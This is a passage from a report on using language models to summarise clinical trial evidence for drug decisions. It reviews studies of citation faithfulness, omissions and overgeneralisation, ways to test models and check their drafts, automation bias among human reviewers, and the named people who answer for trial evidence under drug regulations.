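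The same request can also return different data next month if someone has updated the database, so the team has to save the results or connect the server to a frozen copy of it.

Restricting what a model can search has a similar drawback, because a safety finding outside the chosen database cannot appear in the answer. The FDA added retrieval to Elsa's predecessor to reduce fabrication, and it confines the model to defined databases of trusted information for each centre, as Tala Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive. This makes the model less likely to answer from memory.

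### Real citations that do not support their sentences

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A list of references often shows only whether the sources exist. In a drug trial, a citation could lead to a real table that contains the cited number but is still unsuitable because it came from an interim analysis since replaced by the final data.

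*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions that required web searches. For the leading closed models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from two tool calls (searches or similar actions) to 150, the share of its claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, which suggests that the models found suitable sources but confused their contents when they had to combine too many. Searching the web differs from searching one trial's files, but these results are a good reason to draft a summary from many narrow questions instead of having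 an agent search 3,000 pages and write it all at once.

The percentages depend heavily on the checker. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge and calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. They counted a claim as unsupported when the model's judgement was uncertain. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

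Most of this difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On examples that people had already judged, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the citations that supported their claims. The most lenient accepted 90% of the good citations, but also 46% of the bad ones. If a sponsor reports that 97% of a summary's citations support its claims, a reader needs to know which checker produced the figure and how well that checker matches human judgement.

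Goo and colleagues offer a way to choose how strict a checker should be. The checker gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. Experts first collect n citations that they have judged to be unsupported and rank them from the lowest score to the highest. To catch a share 1 − α of bad citations, the team sets the threshold at the score in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

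With 99 bad citations and a target of 95%, k is 95. The checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 95th on the list. A new bad citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so the chance of catching it is at least 95%. This holds only if the new citations resemble the ones the experts judged. A threshold set on journal articles may not work for laboratory tables. The checker may also flag many good citations, which someone then has to read.

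### Types of error and how often they occur

The table shows five types of error that a summary of the invented trial might contain. All the details are made up.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The summary cites a dose-finding study that nobody ran | Look up the source |
| Wrong number | It gives the placebo group's nausea rate as the drug's | Compare the statement with the table |
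| Overgeneralisation | "The drug is safe for the liver", from 240 patients over 24 weeks | Compare the patients, dose and duration |
| Omission | It leaves out three patients with raised liver enzymes | Start from the sources and search the summary |
| Counting without weighing | "Three of four studies show a benefit", when only the fourth was well run | Have an expert judge each study's quality |

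Models that work from supplied documents now seem to omit information much more often than they fabricate it. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite a hospital evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patient records. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on questions about research into microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's long answers had 68 omissions but no hallucinations or distortions.

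Not all of those omissions were mistakes, because Gemini and the experts partly selected different facts. In 51 cases, Gemini included correct information that the experts had left out. Smaller models were less reliable. GPT-5 Nano produced seven hallucinations or distortions, some of which affected its assessment of how strong the evidence was. A company that switches to a cheaper model therefore needs to repeat its tests.

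Language models still make unsupported claims in some kinds of summary. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 trials from the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Each model wrote separate summaries of every trial for healthcare providers, patients and payers, 1,800 in all. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Register entries are often terse, so a model writing for patients may add explanations that aren't in the entry.

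Recent models copy numbers fairly accurately on average, but their accuracy varies widely between documents. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven models on papers about how calcium binds to proteins. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected values and conditions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. But on one paper Opus 4.7 scored 0% while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%, and on another Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% while GPT-5.5 got everything right. An average above 90% therefore gives little assurance to a sponsor whose approval depends on one trial.

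Older models did worse. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies for a guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models extracted between 28% and 81% of the outcome data without error, and most of the errors were missing values.

The largest set of measurements of overgeneralisation also covers older models. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from March 2025. They checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "patients in the trial had fewer strokes" might become "the drug prevents strokes". The odds of a broad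 conclusion of this kind were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries of the same medical articles.

Asking models to be accurate often made their summaries overgeneralise more. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one in 65 cases with a plain instruction and in 80 with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly with the same instruction, from 31 to 24. The measure is strict, since it counts changes of tense that can be harmless, and newer models may behave differently. But a company shouldn't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt makes the summary more cautious. If the prompt instead requires the number of patients, the dose and the duration beside each result, it is at least easy to check whether the summary includes them.

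According to Turow, the FDA's Steven Musser warned in May 2026 about counting studies without weighing their quality. The best evidence of this fault comes from *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 models available by May 2025 on 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers assess medical evidence. The researchers gave each model the studies that the reviewers had used, or only the abstracts where the full text was not freely available. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time.

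The models did better when more of the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' answer, as one would expect if the models tended to follow the majority. None showed the experts' scepticism towards weak studies. A more recent test, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, found that a model's ratings of 29 trials matched expert judgements about 75% of the time. Human raters using the same rating tool also often disagree. A model can therefore help list a trial's weaknesses, but an expert should decide how much they matter.

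### Testing before use

Before a company uses a model to summarise a new trial, experts should write reference answers for several past trials. For each trial, two experts can independently list the facts a summary must contain and grade how serious each omission would be, then settle their differences. The company compares the model's drafts with these lists.

The test has to cover the facts that people will rely on. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a study that reported perfect extraction in infectious disease reviews. In that study, OpenAI's o3 filled in seven fields, including the place, the time and a short summary, from the first 10,000 characters of each article. No field was specifically for a number such as an effect size, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could extract a trial's results.

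Expert answers also contain mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. AI models did most of this checking, so the counts are probably not exact, but the problem is too common to ignore. One useful way to find such mistakes is to check the original paper when almost every model disagrees with the reference answer, which is how the researchers in the calcium study found several errors in the reference data.

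The experts also need written rules for deciding what is serious. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same medical details without such rules, Fox and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written guide, reached 0.66. Clinicians also disagree, so a company can't expect a model to agree with its experts more often than they agree with each other. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians' judgements of important omissions matched with an F1 score of 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for another set of medical notes.

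Because a model may write a different draft each time, the company should run every test case more than once. Suppose a model omits the liver findings from one draft in five. A single test run then has an 80% chance of not showing the omission. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs 14 runs, since the chance that all 14 drafts include the findings is 0.8^14, or about 4%.

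A model can give the same answer on repeated runs and still be wrong. In Oami and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same outcome data across three sessions more often than ChatGPT-4o (57% against 45%), but its data were correct less often (28% against 64%).

### Testing again after a change

A new version of a model can have a better total score and still be worse at something important. Suppose a company has 40 past trials, each with a known safety problem. The old version mentions the problem in 36 summaries and the new version in 37. The new version finds four problems that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one found. If those three all concern the liver, the company should not use the new version for a drug that may harm the liver. It can discover this only by running both versions on the same frozen files and comparing the summaries case by case.

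Changes to the instructions also require a new test. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used older OpenAI models to summarise abstracts of medical trials for a newsletter. With the instruction "Summarize this abstract", 45% of the summaries gave the correct number of participants. With detailed instructions that listed what to include, 85% did. Making instructions less detailed could therefore reduce accuracy by as much, even if the model stayed the same. New search software or a new layout for study reports also requires a new test.

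The team should keep some test cases that it never uses to improve the instructions. Otherwise the final score may be too high, as the EMA's scores for Scientific Explorer may be.

REN Bench, the FDA's automated tool for such tests, compares models' outputs with the agency's own data. Automation lets the agency repeat a large test whenever it changes models, as it did with Elsa.

Turow doesn't report which questions REN Bench contains, how it scores the answers or what score a model must reach. If the benchmark checks only whether the statements in an output match the FDA's data, it will not detect omissions. If it compares summaries with past reviews, a model could pass by leaving out whatever earlier reviewers left out. FDA officials at the conference also said that quality assurance includes validating prompts. This is sensible, because a model's performance with one prompt may be a poor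 guide to its performance when a reviewer writes another.

The FDA has supported at least one more public effort, a benchmark based on drug labels. According to the agency's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), Russ Altman of Stanford and colleagues worked with its Office of Generic Drugs to build the benchmark. Labels are much shorter and more standardised than a trial's full files, so a good score on them would be encouraging but not enough to show that a model can summarise those files.

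### What 300 correct statements show

Suppose a company draws 300 statements at random from many of a model's summaries, checks each against its source and finds no error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the errors by luck. If the true rate is p and the statements are independent, the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

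(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the company checks 300 statements and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the statements are wrong. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate bound, so the company would need about 3,000 statements without an error to lower it to 0.1%. If it found one error among the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

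At an error rate of 1%, a summary of 200 statements would still contain two wrong ones on average. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they missed a quarter, the bound would be about 1.3%.

Statements from the same summary are often not independent because they rely on the same table, so one misread column could make 20 of them wrong. Taking 300 statements from two summaries would therefore give much weaker evidence than taking three from each of 100 summaries. The result applies only to the model version, instructions and type of document that the company tested.

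The calculation doesn't measure omissions. A fact that the model left out can't be selected, however large the sample, so a summary with only one true sentence would pass the test.

### Finding the three liver cases

To find omissions, a checker has to start with the sources and see whether each important fact appears in the summary. Asking another language model to compare the two texts for omissions doesn't work well. Fox and colleagues tested this on medical notes, pairing an intact version with one that contained a single error. When a fact had been added or altered, the AI checkers ranked the flawed version below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on their setup. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

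The checkers improved when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the transcript, then look for each fact in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. Another flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, so a company should not rely on a language model for this check when an ordinary program can do it.

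In the invented trial, an ordinary program can find results that the summary left out. A statistician writes a query that searches the trial database, covering all 240 patients, for every ALT result more than three times the laboratory's upper limit of normal. The query returns three patients, with peaks of 3.4, 4.1 and 6.2 times the limit. The checker finds none of them in the summary and sends the list to a physician, who decides what the executive needs to know. The query should also return each patient's bilirubin, a substance that the liver normally clears from the blood, because high ALT with high bilirubin is a much stronger sign of serious liver injury than high ALT alone.

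The program has to search every patient's records, because a checker who read the complete records of 60 of the 240 patients, picked at random, would have a 42% chance of missing all three.

Some findings appear only in written documents, for example when a patient had a blood test at a local hospital and the result never entered the database. The checker should also search the reports for "ALT", "SGPT" (an older name for the same enzyme), "transaminase" and "hepatic enzyme increased".

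These searches find only what somebody thought to list, but Lin and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need a fixed list. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's records doctors would cover in their summary. For a new patient, the model selects the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether an AI-written summary covers them. In a test on 25 summaries, this method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance.

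A drug company could train a similar model on its own past study reports, but the model would learn the habits of their writers. If they usually left out a few patients with raised enzymes and no symptoms, the model would also rank such patients low. The company would still need fixed rules for known dangers, such as listing every serious side effect, every patient who stopped treatment and every laboratory result beyond a set limit.

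Even fixed rules can miss a pattern across many patients. If ALT doubled in 60 patients on the drug but never exceeded three times the limit, the liver query would return nothing. The statistician should therefore also compare the average change in ALT between the drug and placebo groups.

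## Checking the summary: what human review catches and misses

Good test results don't guarantee that the next summary is right, so a qualified person has to check each draft before anyone relies on it. That person must verify what the draft contains and look for what is missing. Reviewers can catch many wrong statements if they have enough time, but they often miss omissions.

### How to check a draft

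The checker should know the subject well enough to recognise a worrying result, and should have access to every source document and the authority to delay the decision. Whoever wrote the prompts and edited the draft is a poor choice, because people tend to read their own work as they meant to write it. In the invented phase 2 trial, a physician who knows how drugs injure the liver could check the safety statements, and a statistician could check the numbers.

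The physician should read the most important sources before opening the draft. For this trial, these would be the main result and the tables of serious side effects, abnormal laboratory values and patients who stopped treatment. The physician then lists what the executive must know and looks for each item in the draft. A physician who read the draft first might search the tables only for the topics it mentions, and so miss the raised liver enzymes, which this draft omits.

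The checkers then go through the draft one statement at a time. For each statement, they find the answer in the cited passage before rereading the draft's version. They compare the number, treatment group, time point and unit, and check whether the wording overstates what the trial found. Finally, they read the whole text without stopping, because a draft can mislead even when every statement is correct. For example, it might spend two paragraphs on mild headaches and half a sentence on a patient who went to hospital.

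### Experiments with wrong AI advice

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" depends on people reviewing AI-generated content effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Most experiments on this have tested doctors making diagnoses, not people checking trial summaries.

One randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

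About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

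The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the second group didn't receive. But wrong AI advice can also reduce accuracy well below what people achieve without help, as it did in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

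A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when the AI falsely marked aneurysms. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

Source links can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with its sources from CORA, an AI system that uses retrieval-augmented generation. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

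The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign convincing citations, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, they had told the physicians to judge the sources separately from whether they believed the answer, as anyone checking an evidence summary must do. Even a reviewer who opens every link can be misled by a passage that seems to support a wrong statement.

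Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably prevent over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the model's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to one row of a table probably makes checking that easy, but a paragraph on why the model treated the liver results as unimportant probably doesn't.

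We can't predict from these results how often a drug reviewer will miss an error. Drug reviewers work in teams, have to answer for their conclusions and often have weeks, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so these differences may reduce it. But a drug file is much harder to check than a short written case, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

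*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared notes that physicians wrote with and without the chatbot's help. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's work wholesale. The trial doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong statement.

### How well people find omissions

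Omissions are harder for reviewers to spot than hallucinations because there is nothing on the page to correct. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists an evaluation of 100 AI-written clinical summaries in which omissions outnumbered hallucinations 25 to two.

*CARE* includes a small experiment that is closer to the work of checking a trial summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of medical documents, with the source text available. For a random selection of documents, software flagged source sentences that the summary had probably omitted. Without these flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. Two clinicians found 70% and 63% of them, while the third found 20%.

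With the flags, reported coverage rose to 79.0%, but this figure includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own detection rate rose only to 60.3%, and that increase could be due to chance. Editing reduced the share of missing facts by about 12 percentage points with or without flags, so the flags didn't make the finished summaries measurably more complete.

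The three clinicians were co-authors of the study, which used a language model to label omissions as important. They may have had good reasons to disagree with the labels. But documents in the two collections averaged only about 50 and 115 sentences, and a reviewer who misses half of the omissions in texts that short is unlikely to do better with 3,000 pages.

### Is the human's authority only nominal?

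Final authority is nominal if the person who holds it cannot realistically change the result. There is a strong argument that this often happens when a model prepares the evidence. The reviewer has too little time to check the draft, sees only what the model selected, and grows less watchful as errors become rarer. Such a reviewer will approve almost anything, so their signature gives others someone to blame but does not make the decision safer.

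Lack of time limits how much a reviewer can check. An executive with one hour could check 20 of the 200 statements in the example at three minutes each, and would have a 65% chance of picking none of the four wrong ones. Reading all 3,000 source pages at two minutes a page would take 100 hours. But managers decide how much time a reviewer gets. Merck reports that its platform saves 100 hours on the first draft of a study report, so a company with similar savings could use ten of those hours for an extra check.

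An executive who gets only a ten-page summary sees just what the model selected, but an FDA statistician who has the trial data is much less limited by the model's selection. Relying on that selection is the most serious of the three problems for a sponsor's internal decisions, but attaching the safety tables would fix much of it with little effort.

The claim about watchfulness is well supported. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on monitoring has found that people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and the monitoring period gets longer. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, one of the two industry consultants O'Connell interviewed calls complacency "a predictable response to a tool that usually gets things right". The experiments can't show how strong this effect would be for drug summaries, because the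 advice in them was wrong far more often. It was wrong in 30% of the later mammogram cases and half of the cases in Pakistan, compared with 2% of the statements in the invented summary.

Summaries can improve even when the reviewer becomes less watchful, if the model makes fewer errors. Suppose an old model makes 20 errors per summary and the reviewer catches 16, leaving four. A new model makes four errors, and the reviewer, who has become careless, catches two, leaving two. Even if the reviewer caught none, the final summary would have no more errors than before, although the remaining ones could be more serious.

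People working without AI also make mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a patient record above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary left out something significant. Models can also find things that experts miss, as Gemini did in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*.

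AI also improved doctors' diagnoses overall in a randomised trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw it first scored 85%. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

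This is a strong reason to use AI, but it doesn't show that the human has real authority. If a model is right 99% of the time and the reviewer always agrees with it, the results will be excellent, but the reviewer will have no influence on them. Authority is better measured by how often the reviewer prevents a wrong result when the model is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where CORA was wrong. That figure would be near zero if their authority were purely nominal.

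Human review can also remove many errors. *For the record*, an article on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Reviewers may challenge a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), partly because the AI raised more false alarms.

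### Comparing the review procedures

The table applies several procedures to the invented summary, in which four of the 200 statements are wrong. Each check takes three minutes, and a checker who looks at a wrong statement notices the error with probability 0.8. The times for reading key sources and for using a second model are rough guesses.

| Procedure | Working time | Chance that at least one wrong statement remains | Finds the liver cases? |
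|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks 50 random statements | 2.5 hours | Over 99% | No |
| One person checks all 200 | 10 hours | 59% | No |
| Two people each check all 200 independently | 20 hours | 15% | No |
| A physician reads key sources before the draft | About 3 hours | Depends on the sources | Yes, if they include the liver results |
| A second model extracts facts, and a person settles differences | About 2 hours | Depends on the model | Possibly |

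**Checking a sample.** To miss all four errors, a random sample of 50 must leave them among the 150 statements that nobody checks. The chance of this is:

(150 × 149 × 148 × 147) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.31

There is about a 31% chance that the sample contains none of the errors. If the checker overlooks one in five of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to 41%. The sample would need 105 statements, more than half of the summary, to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

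Checking a sample is therefore a poor way to correct a summary, but it can help a company decide whether a draft needs a full check. If the company checks everything after finding one error, the sample of 50 would lead to a full check 59% of the time. The company should check every statement about doses, serious side effects and the main result, and sample only the rest.

Suppose a person checks all 200 statements in a summary, four of which are wrong, and has an 80% chance of catching each error. At three minutes per statement, the check takes 10 hours. If the checker catches or misses each error independently, the chance of catching all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so at least one remains about 59% of the time. If all four errors came from the same misread column, the checker might notice the problem once and correct them all, or miss all four. With an 80% chance of noticing the problem,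 all four errors would remain 20% of the time.

Neither of these checks would find the liver cases, because both start from statements in the summary.

**Reading key sources first** is the only procedure in the table designed to reveal an omission before the draft can influence the reader. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

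Everett and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from having physicians assess a case before seeing the AI's analysis. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone performed at least as well as the physicians it helped, so its influence was usually an advantage. Reading the sources first is most useful when the model is wrong, which a reviewer can't know in advance.

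The reviewer's notes should stay out of the model's input until it has finished its draft. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the supposedly independent AI analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in only 3% of cases. A model given the reviewer's answer may repeat it, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

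A manager can insert mistakes into a draft summary without telling the reviewer and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to a scan. Some of the planted mistakes should be deletions, because a reviewer who catches every wrong number may still overlook a missing fact.

One draft isn't enough to measure a reviewer's detection rate reliably. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If they find 80 of 100 across many drafts, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. But a planted error could reach the executive, so someone other than the reviewer must keep a list and remove every one. Using copies of old summaries is safer, though reviewers may behave differently if they realise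 it is a test.

If two people independently check all 200 statements, each error has a 4% chance of escaping both, and the chance that at least one of the four errors survives falls to 15%. Independence is difficult to achieve, and if the second person catches only half of the errors that the first missed, the chance that at least one survives is 34%. The second reviewer should therefore work from a clean copy without the first reviewer's notes or signature.

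Two reviewers may also disagree about what matters. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. A company should give both reviewers' full lists to whoever settles the differences, not just the items on which they agree.

**Using a second model.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The researchers had made the advice wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate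 the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

A traffic light warns about wrong statements by marking them, so it can't warn about something the summary omits. Fox and colleagues showed that models are poor at finding omissions when they simply compare a text with its source. It is better to have the second model extract the important facts from the sources without seeing the draft, so that a person can compare those facts with the draft.

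Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose a similar division of work for reviews of published studies in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. One person and one AI tool each extract the data, and a second person settles the differences. The two tools they tested scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1, but the second person is essential because 4% of the extracted data was made up.

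For the invented summary, a sensible combination would take about 15 hours. The physician spends three hours on the key sources, including the liver results, before opening the draft. One checker then spends 10 hours going through all 200 statements, and another spends two hours independently checking the 40 that could most easily change the decision. If all four errors were among those 40, there would still be a 15% chance that at least one went undetected, but the executive would know about the three patients.

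### Loss of skill and shortage of staff

People learn to check summaries partly by writing them. A reviewer who has written 30 safety summaries from the tables knows where liver results tend to appear and which footnotes matter. If a model writes every first draft, new reviewers may never learn this, and experienced ones may get out of practice.

The studies of mammograms and brain scans offer some indirect support for Athni's prediction that using AI will cause skills to decline at the FDA, because the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong advice. However, the studies compared people with different amounts of experience and didn't follow anyone who began to use AI, so they can't show that using it causes skills to decline.

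A regulator or company could have reviewers write one summary in ten without AI, and have new staff write their first several that way. This would take extra time, but it would show how many mistakes people make unaided, which is a fair baseline for judging the model's drafts.

Managers can also watch for changes in how people review. In O'Connell's interview, the consultant Brice Dreamer suggests investigating if the correction rate drops to zero or review time suddenly falls. Either could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, since a careful reviewer would still find them.

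The FDA has to maintain these skills after losing many experienced staff. According to BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*, staffing at the drug centre fell by 13% between 30 June and 30 September 2025, with 746 people leaving and six joining. PharmaVoice reports that many managers with decades of experience took early retirement. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials said the departures were slowing contact with the agency and making its advice worse.

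In Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*, an FDA spokesperson described plans to hire more than 1,000 people, including reviewers. But departures from the drug centre still exceeded hiring in the second quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. In November, a lawyer quoted by Bilodeau thought the staff shortages were unlikely to end soon. New staff will also need time to gain experience, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI output.

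The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an analysis that found reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025. The analysis leaves out drugs still awaiting a decision at the end of the year. Meeting a deadline also doesn't show how thoroughly someone checked the evidence.

If an FDA team used 40 summaries a year, each the length of the invented one, checking every statement once would take 400 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Checking 50 statements in each would take 100 hours, and a manager with several empty posts may be tempted to choose this shorter check.

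## Naming the person who decides

A physician who finds the three omitted liver cases still has to get somebody to act on them. Drug law helps because it has long made named people responsible for evidence and decisions. Most of these duties predate language models, and they make no exception for text that a model drafted.

### Signatures on a sponsor's evidence

A US sponsor that wants to start testing a drug in people must name several people in its application, under section 312.23 of the federal regulations (eCFR). The sponsor or its authorised representative signs the cover sheet, which also names the person who monitors the trials and whoever evaluates safety information as it arrives. Elsewhere, the sponsor must give the identity and qualifications of the people who evaluated the animal and laboratory studies and "concluded that it is reasonably safe to begin" the trials.

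This last requirement is to name the people who made a judgement, who may not include the person who signed the form. It also applies to the kind of summary that AutoIND drafted in the Takeda test. The named people must have evaluated "the results of such studies", so a toxicologist who read only the model's draft would not meet the requirement.

But the requirement covers only animal and laboratory studies. When a sponsor moves from phase 2 to phase 3, it doesn't have to identify anyone who examined the human data and concluded that a larger trial was reasonably safe. Someone in regulatory affairs who wasn't at the meeting may sign the cover sheet for the new protocol. In the invented example, the FDA might never learn the name of the executive who approved phase 3.

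Under E3, a guideline that US, European and Japanese regulators agreed with the drug industry in 1995, a clinical study report lists its authors, including the responsible statistician. The principal or coordinating investigator, or the sponsor's responsible medical officer, signs it. In the guideline's sample wording, the signatory confirms that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it "accurately describes the conduct and results of the study". A report could omit three patients with liver findings without containing a false sentence, but a careful physician would still refuse to sign it, because the omission would make its description of the results inaccurate.

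eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* allows a marketing application to be signed by the applicant or by an attorney, agent or other authorised official. On the application form, the signatory certifies that the data have been reviewed and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The form also warns that a wilfully false statement is a crime. A signatory who believed a model's wrong draft would not have made a wilfully false statement, so the threat of prosecution does little to prevent careless reliance on the model.
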